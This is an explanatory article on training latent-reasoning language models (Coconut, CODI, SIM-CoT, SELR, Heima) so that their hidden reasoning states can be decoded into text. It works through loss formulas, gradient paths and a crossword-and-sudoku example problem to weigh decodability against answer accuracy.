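# Answer accuracy and the decodability of latent reasoning states in language models

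## What are latent reasoning states, and what does it mean to decode them?

A latent reasoning model does its intermediate work on a problem in lists of numbers inside the model and writes only the answer, whereas most language models that reason first write out steps that a person can read. Decoding the latent model's internal states means turning those numbers into words, and some researchers now train models so that this translation works. The effect of this training on the answers is much less clear.

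### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It converts each token into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers that mix information between positions. Much of this research still uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, in which each list has 768 numbers. The last layer's output at the last position is the hidden state. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, the hidden state holds everything the model needs to predict the next token. An output layer converts it into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The model picks one of these tokens and adds its embedding to the input for the next round.

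Explicit chain of thought uses this cycle to reason. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses the example of Carmen, who needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and who solves three crosswords and eight sudokus over a weekend. To find the total time she spends, a model with an explicit chain of thought writes 10×3=30, then 5×8=40, then 30+40=70, and answers 70. Each written step goes back in as input, so the model can use the 30 and the 40 when it comes to the addition.

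The drawback is that every round reduces 768 continuous numbers to a single choice from a fixed list, and many of the tokens in an ordinary chain of thought serve only to make the sentences fluent.

### The latent loop

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took out the choice of token. Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), runs like this:

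1. The model processes the question, followed by a marker that opens the latent phase.
2. The hidden state at that marker becomes the first latent state, z₁. No token comes out. Instead z₁ goes straight back in, in the slot where the next token's embedding would normally go.
3. The model runs again on the question, the marker and z₁, which yields z₂, and so on.
4. After a fixed number of rounds a closing marker goes in, and the model returns to ordinary text and writes the answer.

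The kth latent state is zₖ = H(x, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁), where x is the question with its opening marker and H is one full pass through the model. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes the state as entering the model "exactly as if it were the embedding of a real word".

Arithmetic problems usually get six rounds. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decided when to stop, but it worked about as well as a fixed number of rounds, so they kept the fixed number. Carmen's three-step problem therefore gets six latent states, as does a one-step problem. Coconut took 0.09 seconds per arithmetic problem on one graphics processor, compared with 0.26 seconds for written reasoning.

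The usual method of training traces an error backwards through the network and adjusts each part slightly. It can't trace an error cleanly through the choice of a token, because that choice is all-or-nothing. The latent loop doesn't involve choosing tokens, so training can use an error in the final answer to change every latent state, back to the first. It can also use an error in anything else the trainer computes from those states.

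### How Coconut and CODI train the loop

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. The answer loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, here 70, after the question and the latent states. The simplest way to train the loop is on the answer loss alone. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way on GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and it answered 14.4% correctly. A model that answered immediately, with no reasoning, got 16.5%. The model had to be taught how to use the six extra passes before they improved its accuracy.

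Coconut solves this by starting with written steps and removing them in stages. For Carmen's problem, the first stage is ordinary training on all three equations. In the second, two latent states replace 10×3=30, and the model must still write 5×8=40, 30+40=70 and the answer. In the third, four latent states replace the first two equations, and in the fourth, six replace all three. For longer problems, one more stage removes any remaining written steps. The loss covers only the remaining text, so training doesn't require the first two states to contain 30, only to make the later text easier to predict. Hao and colleagues point out that the model can therefore learn representations of a step that differ from the human one.

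With this schedule, GPT-2 reached 34.1%, compared with 42.9% using a written chain of thought. The gain looks smaller in bigger models. In a shorter training run on Llama 3 8B, Coconut scored 43.6%, compared with 42.2% for the same model without reasoning.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed the remaining gap on the stages, since a model that forgets something at one stage carries the damage into the next. CODI has no stages. A single model learns two jobs side by side. As teacher, it learns to write out the solution. As student, it runs six latent states and then answers. A third term ties the jobs together at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher has the written steps in view and the student has only its latent states, and training shrinks the difference between their hidden states at the colon, layer by layer, by moving the student towards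 the teacher. The total is a weighted sum:

loss = α × (teacher's text loss) + β × (student's answer loss) + γ × (difference at the colon)

When Shen and colleagues removed the third term, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Their method also leaves the last written step out of the teacher's text, and accuracy fell to 31.7% when they kept it in. With that step included, the teacher can copy 70 from "30+40=70", which leaves its hidden state at the colon with a copied number and little trace of the reasoning behind it. The full method came close to written reasoning on GPT-2 (43.7% against 44.1%) but fell six points short on the larger Llama 3.2 1B (55.6% against 61.6%).

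CODI, like Coconut, does not specify what the six states should hold. Its target is at the colon, which comes after those states.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, call this weak supervision because the states are trained only through their effect on later text, on the answer, or on a summary signal such as the hidden state at the colon. Under strong supervision, training matches the latent states to individual steps or text tokens. Their examples are CoLaR, which uses the average of the vectors of several consecutive written tokens as a target, and SIM-CoT (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which adds a decoding loss that penalizes the model when a second network cannot write out step k from state k. The labels describe how training constrains the states, not what data it requires, and both weak methods need a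 full set of written solutions.

Later work treats Coconut and CODI as the starting points for this family of methods. For example, *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a progression from Coconut's loop to CODI's distillation and then to SIM-CoT's step-by-step supervision.

### The problems they train on

Almost all of these methods use the same training data. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, found that their approach needed far more examples than the 7,000 or so training problems in GSM8k. They prompted GPT-4 80,000 times, each time showing it five GSM8k problems and asking for five new ones. They then threw out results with broken formatting or steps that did not lead to the stated answer. Coconut and CODI use a version called GSM8k-Aug,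 which has 385,620 training problems. Its solutions consist only of equations like Carmen's, about 20 tokens per problem. Testing uses the 1,319 original GSM8k test problems.

The format is convenient for decoding latent states. Solutions divide cleanly into steps, which makes it clear what a state might hold, and a program can check whether a decoded equation is right. The format also makes the task easier. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a version that keeps the sentences around the equations, its accuracy fell to 35.3% with CODI and 34.8% with written reasoning.

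In October 2026, *Sep-Latent* (2026), which compresses reasoning at separator tokens, and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) both still used GSM8k-Aug as their training set. Nearly everything known about decodable latent states therefore comes from short problems like these and from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The findings may not carry over to long proofs or large programming tasks, which don't come already divided into a few short equations.

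### Reading a state

The easiest way to decode a latent state is to apply the output layer, which the loop skipped. This layer scores every token in the vocabulary against the state, and the highest-scoring tokens give a rough reading of it. The method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used it on a Coconut model built on GPT-2 as the model worked on Carmen's problem, which it answered correctly.

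| Position | Among the three highest-scoring tokens | Place in the written solution |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3, 10 | numbers in the first step |
| State 2 | 30 | result of 10×3 |
| State 3 | "whereas", an end-of-text marker | none apparent |
| State 4 | 5, 8 | numbers in the second step |
| State 5 | 40 | result of 5×8 |
| State 6 | 30 | first result again |
| Output after state 6 | 70 | result of 30+40 |

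This match is surprisingly good, given that the model was not trained to produce one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that it may be an artifact of training, since Coconut and CODI both train on the written solutions. They also suggest that models that learn latent reasoning another way may be harder to decode.

This reading still has gaps. The multiplication and addition signs are missing, as they usually are in such projections, so a person has to supply them. State 3 has no obvious meaning. A trained decoder like SIM-CoT's can fill the gaps by writing out a whole equation from a single state, but the decoder is also a language model, so some of the fluency may come from the decoder rather than the state.

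### Correct, decodable, faithful

That table doesn't by itself show that the model multiplied, multiplied again and added, because correctness, decodability and faithfulness each need separate evidence. The answer is correct if the model writes 70. The states are decodable if some stated method recovers the reasoning steps from them, and one method may succeed where another fails. The decoded steps are faithful if they describe the computation that actually produced the 70.

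Ouali and colleagues measured a gap between the first two. Their model refines random noise into a whole block of latent vectors at once, instead of using the loop. They took two answers from each block, one from the model itself and one from the written steps that a separate decoder produced from the block. In their default setting, the model's own answers were right 47.1% of the time and the decoded ones 53.2%. So a latent state can be decoded into a sound solution even when the model that produced it gets the answer wrong. The decoder probably accounts for part of the difference, because it writes one token at a time and can correct for small errors in the state, as Ouali and colleagues acknowledge.

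Faithfulness is harder to establish, because an unfaithful reading can look the same as a faithful one. Suppose the model has seen so many problems like Carmen's that it gets directly from the numbers in the question to 70, while 30 and 40 are present in the latent states but affect nothing. The answer would be correct and the table would look the same. A route that doesn't depend on the latent states is called a shortcut, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) lists shortcuts through the prompt as one reason decodable states may play no part in the reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also caution that finding the expected steps in the states does not prove that the model used them.

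A similar gap appears in written reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read carry digits from a model's internal states partway through a calculation, while the model's leading answer usually kept changing until near the end.

Correct answers don't guarantee faithful reasoning either, because a model can become more accurate while depending less on the facts that settle the question. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tracked a GPT-2 Coconut model as it trained on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that ask which of two made-up categories something belongs to. They edited one premise in each puzzle so that the other answer became correct. Over ten epochs, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Among the puzzles the model answered correctly before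 the edit, the share where it switched to the new correct answer afterward fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

Decoded text is faithful only if it matches what is in the latent state and that state drives the answer. A decoding loss directly optimizes only the match between the text and the state.

People want decodable states partly because they hope to supervise what a model is doing, so it matters whether requiring such states lowers accuracy. The work by Deng and colleagues that produced GSM8k-Aug gave an early hint that it might. Their system, built on GPT-2 Medium, had no loop and replaced the written steps with one vector per layer. Training first tied each vector to a token of the written solution. At that point the vectors decoded into recognisable equations, and the system got 11.2% of validation problems right. After the researchers tuned it for the answer alone, accuracy rose to 21.9%,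 but the vectors decoded into unrelated fragments such as "victimized" and "delinqu".

The tuning no longer required the vectors to be readable, and they may have lost their readability for that reason alone. The result therefore doesn't establish that tuning for the answer itself makes vectors unreadable. Testing this requires a comparison with a system tuned for the answer under an objective that still rewards readable vectors, such as one that combines an answer loss with a decoding loss.

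## How can one training objective ask for both correct answers and decodable states?

Training lowers the sum of two penalties. One grows when the model gives too little probability to the correct answer, and the other grows when a decoder can't recover the written steps from the latent states. Deng and colleagues used only the first penalty in their final round of tuning.

### The two terms

The general form is:

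total loss = answer loss + λ × decoding loss

The decoding loss applies the same measure as the answer loss, but to the written steps. A decoder receives one or more latent states and predicts the tokens of the matching step one at a time, and each correct token adds its negative log probability to the loss. The trainer chooses a number λ in advance, which sets the weight of the decoding loss relative to the answer loss. At λ = 0 the model trains on the answer alone, and at a very large λ the answer loss has little effect on training.

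In symbols, for a question x with K written steps:

answer loss = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | x, z₁, …, z_K, earlier answer tokens)

decoding loss = −Σₖ Σₜ log q(yₖₜ | zₖ, earlier tokens of step k)

Here aₜ is the tth token of the answer, yₖₜ is the tth token of step k, p is the reasoning model's probability and q is the decoder's. Other versions of the decoding loss give the decoder more input than zₖ alone, which matters a good deal.

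The "earlier tokens" are the correct ones from the training data, regardless of what the decoder would have written. In Carmen's first step, 10×3=30, the decoder already has "10×3=" as input when it predicts 30, so a decoder that can multiply doesn't need the latent state to get the result. The state has to supply what the decoder can't infer on its own, which is mostly the 10, the multiplication sign and the 3. A low decoding loss on this step therefore doesn't show that the state contains the result.

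The sum also has no term that compares the decoded steps with the answer. Both losses act on the same states, but a model can lower one while the other stays high. If the decoded chain is correct but the answer is wrong, the mismatch adds no penalty beyond the ordinary answer loss.

### How the decoding loss reaches the reasoning model

Training adjusts a network by computing a gradient, a list of slopes that give how much the loss would rise or fall if each number in the network changed slightly. For the decoding loss to change what the states contain, these slopes have to get from the decoder back into the reasoning model. With Carmen's third step, 30+40=70, the path looks like this:

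1. The reasoning model runs its loop and produces z₁, z₂ and z₃.
2. The decoder takes z₃ and predicts the first token of the step. Suppose it gives the correct token, 30, a probability of 0.4.
3. The slope of the loss with respect to the decoder's score for 30 is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. It is negative because a higher score for 30 would lower the loss.
4. Working backwards through the decoder's layers, training arrives at the decoder's input, z₃. In GPT-2 this gives 768 slopes, one for each number in the state.
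5. Training can't edit z₃ directly, because z₃ is the output of a computation. It continues backwards into the weights of the reasoning model that computed z₃. The model also used z₁ and z₂ as inputs to that computation, so the slopes reach those states as well.

Write θ for the reasoning model's weights and ℓₖ for the decoding loss on step k. The gradient is then:

d(decoding loss)/dθ = Σₖ (∂ℓₖ/∂zₖ) × (dzₖ/dθ)

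The decoder supplies ∂ℓₖ/∂zₖ and the latent loop supplies dzₖ/dθ. Since zₖ = H(x, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁), the loop's part expands into:

dzₖ/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ₖ₎ (∂H/∂zⱼ) × (dzⱼ/dθ)

Because of the sum over earlier states, a mistake in decoding step 3 can change the first state. The gradient of the answer loss also flows back through the same loop, and each update follows the weighted total of the two gradients.

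Training also updates the decoder's weights, so it can lower the decoding loss either by moving the states towards ones the decoder already reads well or by making the decoder better at reading the states as they are. A low final loss doesn't show how much each change contributed.

A decoder trained afterwards on frozen states can only learn to read the states it is given. After training the reasoning model, the trainer holds θ fixed, saves the states and fits the decoder to them. No gradient reaches the reasoning model, so its states and answers don't change. If z₁ has lost the multiplication sign, the decoder can learn to guess the most likely sign but can't recover the lost information. This kind of decoder therefore can't lower the reasoning model's accuracy, and its results can't show whether training that model for decodability would.

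Training a decoder can leave a model's internal states unchanged even when the decoder is the model itself. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) feed a language model's internal vectors back into the same model in place of a word and have it describe them. They keep the model frozen and train only a small adapter, with at most a few thousand parameters, on vectors that already have labels.

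### SIM-CoT: one state, one step, a second network

SIM-CoT is the closest match to the formulas above. Wei and colleagues add a decoder with the same architecture as the reasoning model. For each step, the decoder receives the state zₖ followed by the embeddings of that step's tokens. The loss skips the state's position because no vocabulary token corresponds to it. The decoder does not receive the question or the other states.

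Carmen's third step adds 30 and 40. The decoder can't get the 30 from z₁, where the first multiplication took place, or the 40 from z₂. Both numbers and the plus sign have to be recoverable from z₃, so the loss pushes the model to carry earlier results forward into the state that uses them.

The published objective has a weight on each term:

total loss = λ_step × decoding loss + λ_lm × answer loss

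Dividing by λ_lm gives the general form with λ = λ_step/λ_lm. The division changes the overall size of the loss, but this matters little because the optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradients anyway. The ratio matters, but the paper gives no value for either weight. Wei and colleagues explain that the gradient of the decoding loss passes through the decoder into the states and from there into the language model.

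SIM-CoT is added to an existing method, which supplies the latent loop. With Coconut, it keeps the schedule that replaces one more written step with latent states every three epochs (passes through the training data). Training continues for 15 epochs after the last replacement. The equations use one vector per step, but these runs use two, as in the original Coconut. With CODI, SIM-CoT has no such schedule and adds its decoding loss to CODI's existing loss terms. In this setup, GPT-2 trains for 40 epochs and Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the study, trains for six.

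After training, the reasoning model can answer without the decoder, using the same amount of compute as plain Coconut or CODI. Anyone who wants to read the states can keep the decoder and apply it to each one. In one example from the paper, about a harvest of 120 watermelons, the decoder turns successive states into 0.3×120=36, 120−36=84, ¾×84=63 and 84−63=21. The last result, 21, is the correct answer.

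According to Wei and colleagues, on short problems the model keeps producing states after it has reached the answer, and these extra states decode into repetitions of the final result. The paper's illustrations omit them, so the chains look tidier there than in the raw output.

### SELR: the reasoning model decodes itself

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train one model both to answer and to explain its latent states, without the second network. They call the method SELR (self-explainable latent reasoning). In the first pass, the model receives the question, and an image if there is one, runs the latent loop and answers. In the second pass, the same model receives an instruction to write out the reasoning, followed by the latent states between an opening and a closing marker. It does not receive the question or the image in this pass.

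If a capable model could see the question, it could ignore the states and solve Carmen's problem again from the start, and the decoding loss would be low whatever the states contained. When the question is hidden, the model has to get the 10 minutes and the three crosswords from the states. It can still use general knowledge of what such solutions look like, but that won't give it these particular numbers.

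SELR has two versions of the decoding loss:

- The whole-chain version gives the model all the latent states at once and scores the entire written solution. It doesn't matter which state holds which step. Carmen's three equations can spread over six states in any arrangement that the model can read back.
- The single-step version gives the model one state and scores one step, much as SIM-CoT does. It needs exactly one state per step, so Carmen's problem gets three states and a five-step problem gets five.

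On each pass, the single-step version scores one randomly chosen step per problem. The steps have either equal chances of being chosen or chances that double from each step to the next. Doubling gives Carmen's steps probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. (The denominator in the printed formula, 2^(K+1) − 1, should be 2^(K+1) − 2. As printed, the probabilities would add up to 14/15.) Zhao and colleagues weight the later steps more heavily because they consider those steps harder.

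Using one state per step is difficult at inference because nobody knows in advance how many steps a new problem needs. Zhao and colleagues found it very hard to train the model to stop by itself, so they used a fixed number of states.

The simplest training procedure uses a fixed number of states from the start and minimizes the sum of the answer loss and the whole-chain loss, each with a weight of 1.0. A more elaborate procedure for text problems has two stages. On GSM8k-Aug, with Llama 3.2 1B, the first stage lasts ten epochs and combines the answer loss with the single-step loss, so that each state learns to hold one equation. The second stage lasts five epochs at a lower learning rate, uses six states for every problem, and replaces the single-step loss with the whole-chain loss. Unlike Coconut, which gradually removes written steps over its stages, SELR keeps the reasoning latent throughout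 and changes only the number of states and the form of the decoding loss.

For images, Zhao and colleagues keep the single-step loss in both stages. Their training set, LLaVA-CoT-100k, has 100,000 questions about images, and every solution has the same three parts: a summary of the task, a caption for the image and a passage of reasoning. So three states are always enough. Each part is far longer than an equation, often several sentences.

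Sharing the weights adds a second route for the gradient. θ now affects the decoding loss through the states, as in SIM-CoT, and also directly, because θ does the decoding:

d(decoding loss)/dθ = (effect of θ as decoder) + Σₖ (∂ℓₖ/∂zₖ) × (dzₖ/dθ)

If the decoding loss's gradient could not pass through the states, the loss would have no effect on the reasoning model in SIM-CoT. In SELR, it would still update the weights that produce the states, so the states would still change, but the updates would no longer be aimed at making them readable. Nothing in the published procedure blocks this gradient, and Zhao and colleagues describe the loss as guiding how the latent thoughts form.

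### Heima: decoders added after training

*Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind CODI) introduced Heima a year earlier. Heima doesn't have a combined objective, though it also reasons about pictures, trains on LLaVA-CoT-100k and has decoders that turn hidden states into text.

The reasoning model starts as an 11-billion-parameter model that can already write out all three parts. Training then replaces each part in turn with a special token. A "thinking of summary" token first replaces the whole summary, then a second token replaces the caption and a third replaces the reasoning passage. A final round of training keeps all three tokens in place and uses the ordinary next-token prediction loss over them and the answer. Since the special tokens are the same for every problem, the model can learn them quickly, and almost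 all the useful training signal comes from the answer.

Three decoders are added only after this, one for each part, and each starts as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. A decoder receives a prompt containing the question and an instruction to explain the thinking. In that prompt, the reasoning model's final hidden state at the special token replaces the token's embedding. The decoder has to write the original summary, caption or reasoning passage.

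The gradients from Heima's decoders stop at the decoder's input and don't reach the reasoning model. The paper says that a "frozen Heima Encoder" (its name for the reasoning model) supplies the hidden states, and its formula for this phase optimizes only the decoder's weights. The decoders therefore can't make the states more readable or change the reasoning model's accuracy.

The decoders also differ in what they read. In Coconut and SIM-CoT, the hidden state itself becomes the next input. In Heima, the model outputs a special token, and that token's fixed embedding becomes the next input. Later positions can still draw on what the model's intermediate layers computed at the special token, but the final hidden state, which the decoder translates, has no direct use except to predict the next token.

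The decoders also receive the question, which SELR's second pass does not. A summary mostly restates the question, so a decoder could write a passable one from the prompt alone. Shen, Wang and colleagues say the summary is the easiest part to reconstruct mainly because it relies on the question. The caption is a better test because no decoder receives the picture. In one of their examples, the question is which brand a car belongs to, and the decoded reasoning mentions a BMW badge. The question doesn't name the brand, so this detail probably came from the hidden state, although any single case could be a lucky guess.

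| | SIM-CoT | SELR | Heima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | a second network with the reasoner's architecture | the reasoning model | three separate 8-billion-parameter models |
| Input besides latent states | none | a fixed instruction | the question and an instruction |
| States per decoding | one | one or all | one |
| Decoding loss changes the reasoner | yes | yes | no |
| Use after training | optional, for reading states | a second pass when someone wants the steps | optional, on saved states |

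### The losses for Carmen's problem

The example below uses invented probabilities to show how the two terms combine. It counts each equation as five tokens and the answer, 70, as one. The probabilities make the third step the hardest, as it might be when one state has to carry both earlier results.

| Step | Invented probabilities, in token order | Sum of negative logs | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
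| 10×3=30 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.99, 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| 5×8=40 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.99, 0.9 | 1.088 | 0.218 |
| 30+40=70 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.99, 0.9 | 2.082 | 0.416 |

The token 30 has the first entry in the third row, 0.4, and contributes −log 0.4 = 0.916, more than any other token. The equals signs contribute almost nothing.

Suppose also that the reasoning model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6. The answer loss is −log 0.6 = 0.511.

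SIM-CoT's formula sums over all the tokens of all the steps, so its decoding loss is 0.667 + 1.088 + 2.082 = 3.837. SELR's whole-chain loss divides by the number of tokens, which gives 3.837/15 = 0.256. (In practice the two decoders would give different probabilities, because they receive different inputs. Keeping the probabilities the same isolates the effect of the formula.) With both weights at 1, the totals are:

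SIM-CoT's formula: 0.511 + 3.837 = 4.348

SELR's formula: 0.511 + 0.256 = 0.767

The decoding loss makes up 88% of the total under SIM-CoT's formula and 33% under SELR's, for the same model with the same abilities.

### Why equal weights don't mean equal pressure

Training changes the states through the gradient, and the gradient of a sum over 15 tokens is 15 times the gradient of their average. On this problem, λ = 1 in SIM-CoT's formula therefore pushes the states as strongly as λ = 15 in SELR's.

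Whether the decoding loss is summed or averaged can reverse the direction of training. For example, an update might make z₃ easier to read but slightly worse for answering. Suppose the decoder's probability for the token 30 in the third step rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which lowers the summed decoding loss by 0.405, while the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which raises the answer loss by 0.182. Under the summed formula, the total loss falls by 0.223, so training would push toward the update. Under the averaged formula, the decoding loss falls by only 0.027 and the total rises by 0.155, so training would push against it.

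The factor of 15 is specific to Carmen's problem. In general, the factor is the number of step tokens divided by the number of answer tokens, because SELR averages both the step loss and the answer loss over their tokens, while SIM-CoT sums both. It is about 20 for a typical GSM8k-Aug solution with a one-token answer. For LLaVA-CoT-100k, which has long captions and reasoning, it could exceed 100 when the answer is short. A summed loss therefore puts more weight on decoding as the written solution gets longer, while an averaged loss keeps the balance between decoding and answering roughly constant.

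SELR's single-step loss spreads the pressure differently again, because it scores only one step at a time. With equal chances, the loss picks Carmen's third step a third of the time and divides by its five tokens, so on average z₃ gets 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15 of the pressure that SIM-CoT's formula would put on it from that step. The first two states get the same. With doubling chances the shares become uneven:

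| State | SIM-CoT, summed | SELR single-step, equal chances | SELR single-step, doubling chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1/15 | 1/35 |
| z₂ | 1 | 1/15 | 2/35 |
| z₃ | 1 | 1/15 | 4/35 |

These shares assume weights of 1 and count only the gradient from each state's own step. The state z₁ also receives part of the gradient from z₃'s step, which flows back through the loop.

SIM-CoT's equations sum the loss over tokens, but the last line of the training pseudocode in its appendix divides the loss by the number of valid positions, meaning the token positions that count towards the loss. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, SIM-CoT averages as SELR does, and most of the fifteenfold difference disappears. The two averages would still differ, because SELR's equations average within each problem, while SIM-CoT's pseudocode pools the tokens of all the steps in a batch before dividing,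 so a problem with a long solution counts for more than one with a short solution.

Since Wei and colleagues also leave out the weights, their paper alone doesn't show how strongly training favored decodability in the SIM-CoT experiments. SELR's weights are known, but using its weight of 1.0 in SIM-CoT's summed formula would produce a very different balance between the losses. A fairer comparison of two such methods would report the size of each loss's gradient at the latent states, or vary λ for each method and compare the full range of results.

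## Why might the two goals help or hinder each other?

The weight on the decoding loss matters most for accuracy when the states that are easiest to decode differ from those that give the best answers. There are good reasons to expect them to differ. But training on the answer alone often produces states so poor that adding a decoding loss could improve both decodability and accuracy.

### Why readable states might give worse answers

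A latent state has a fixed length, so information stored for the decoder could take up space needed for the answer. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on how much information written and latent solutions can hold. A written solution of N tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most N × log₂V bits. A latent solution carries at most T × g × d × B bits, for T steps, g vectors per step, d numbers per vector and B reliable bits per number.

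A GPT-2 token carries at most 15.6 bits, so the five tokens in Carmen's first equation carry at most 78. A state of 768 numbers could hold 768 bits even if each number reliably stored only one, which is almost ten times the equation's maximum. Storage capacity is therefore unlikely to be the limit. The limit is probably how much information the model's layers and the decoder can learn to write into a state and read back out, which these bounds don't measure.

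Some experiments suggest that one vector per step holds too little information. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a decoding loss, accuracy was 34.9% with one vector per step and 39.1% with two. In short training runs of SELR on Llama 3.2 1B, Zhao and colleagues got 18.1% accuracy with two latent states, 31.7% with six and no further gain with eight. However, each extra vector also gives the model another pass of computation, so neither result separates the effect of extra storage from that of extra computation.

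The model can attend to the question when it answers, but the decoders in SIM-CoT and SELR can't, so the latent states have to hold a second copy of the question's numbers. That copy may take up space in the states without helping the model answer.

Written steps can also omit information that the answer depends on. This matters little for arithmetic, where the equations contain nearly all of it, but more for images. In *VITAL*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about medical images using up to four latent states. They added two losses, one for a text decoder that writes each reasoning step from its latent state, and one for a small network that predicts, from each state, the visual features of the relevant part of the image. The accuracy figures below are averages over two test sets from the same sources as the training data.

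| Training losses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.5% |
| Answer and text decoding | 52.3% |
| Answer and image features | 67.8% |
| All three | 81.1% |

Adding the image features to the text loss raised accuracy by 29 points, so latent states trained to decode into the written steps probably still lacked visual detail. The text loss also helped, adding 13 points on top of the image features. Part of the gain from the image features may come from extra labels, because the features come from regions outlined in existing medical datasets. The baseline is also unclear, because the paper lists the same scores for answer-only latent training as for fine-tuning the model to answer directly.

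The opposite problem is wording that the answer doesn't need. If Carmen's solution began "First, work out how long the crosswords take", the decoding loss would count each of those words as heavily as the tokens in 10×3=30. A decoder can learn stock phrases by itself, but where the phrasing varies, the state has to record which version the training text used. The bare equations of GSM8k-Aug mostly avoid this, unlike the long captions in LLaVA-CoT-100k. Cui and colleagues also describe a hypothesis that a single state can hold several routes to the answer at once. If so, making the state spell out one particular step might displace the other routes.

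### A toy model of the conflict

Let a be the state that gives the best answer and b the state that is easiest to decode. Suppose that each loss grows with the square of the distance from its best state:

total loss = |z − a|² + λ|z − b|²

The gradient is 2(z − a) + 2λ(z − b), and setting it to zero gives the best compromise:

z = (a + λb)/(1 + λ)

This point lies on the straight line from a to b, a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the way along. If D is the distance between a and b, the two losses there are:

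answer loss = λ²D²/(1 + λ)²

decoding loss = D²/(1 + λ)²

With D = 1:

| λ | Answer loss | Decoding loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.008 |

The first gains in decodability barely raise the answer loss. Increasing λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the decoding loss by 0.17 and raises the answer loss by only 0.008, whereas increasing it from 1 to 10 lowers the decoding loss by a further 0.24 but raises the answer loss by 0.58. The early increase is small because the answer loss is nearly flat around its minimum at a. Any smooth loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so this part of the toy model may well apply to real training.

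If a = b, then D = 0 and there is no conflict. Both losses are zero at every λ.

### What the toy model leaves out

The main simplification is that a and b are single points. In a real model, many states can lead to the same answer, and many can decode into the same equation. Suppose a state has two numbers, u and v, with an answer loss of (u − 1)² and a decoding loss of (v − 1)². The state (1, 1) brings both losses to zero. If the answer depends on only some of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 state, the decoder may be able to use the others.

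Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. Their baseline, GPT-2 trained on a schedule like Coconut's, reached 31.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 23.2% when they added a squared-distance loss, much like the toy model's second term, that pulled each state towards the average embedding of the tokens in its step. It rose to 34.9% when they instead added a decoder, as in SIM-CoT. The decoder only has to be able to recover the step from the state, so the state doesn't need to be at any particular point.

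An average is also a poor target because it discards order. The steps 40−30=10 and 40−10=30 contain the same five tokens, so they have the same average. To test how much this matters, Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer from the true averages alone. That model reached 41.2% accuracy, compared with 43.1% for written reasoning. This two-point gap looks small next to the drop to 23.2%, although they describe the information loss as severe. Most of that drop probably came from the model's failure to produce the averages accurately.

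The toy model also treats a and b as fixed. In practice, b moves as the decoder learns to read new kinds of states, and a moves as the reasoning model changes how it uses them. Real models also have more than one latent state, and changing the first affects all the later ones. Finally, the toy answer loss is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at a, so training on it alone would always reach a. Real training often gets stuck at a worse solution, and a decoding loss might help in those cases.

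### Why the answer alone gives too little guidance

If a model can get from Carmen's question to 70 by a shortcut, its answer loss is the same whether its latent states contain 30 and 40 or noise, so training does not favor the states that hold the reasoning. *MUX* (2026) and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) both argue that this lack of guidance encourages shortcuts. A shortcut that works on the training problems can fail on new ones.

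Hao and colleagues had already found that latent states trained on the answer alone didn't beat answering immediately. Chen and colleagues found the same in three further comparisons:

| Model and task | No reasoning | Latent states, answer loss only | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 18.7% | 18.3% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 33.0% | 33.8% | 60.2% |
| ProntoQA, logic puzzles | 78.6% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

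On the logic puzzles, a Coconut-style schedule brought latent reasoning to 97.4%, so the latent format itself wasn't the obstacle.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient, which was large at the first latent state and weak at the other five. They conclude that the model relied on the early states and never learned to use the later ones. The loop causes some of this imbalance, because the first state's gradient includes everything that flows back through the states after it.

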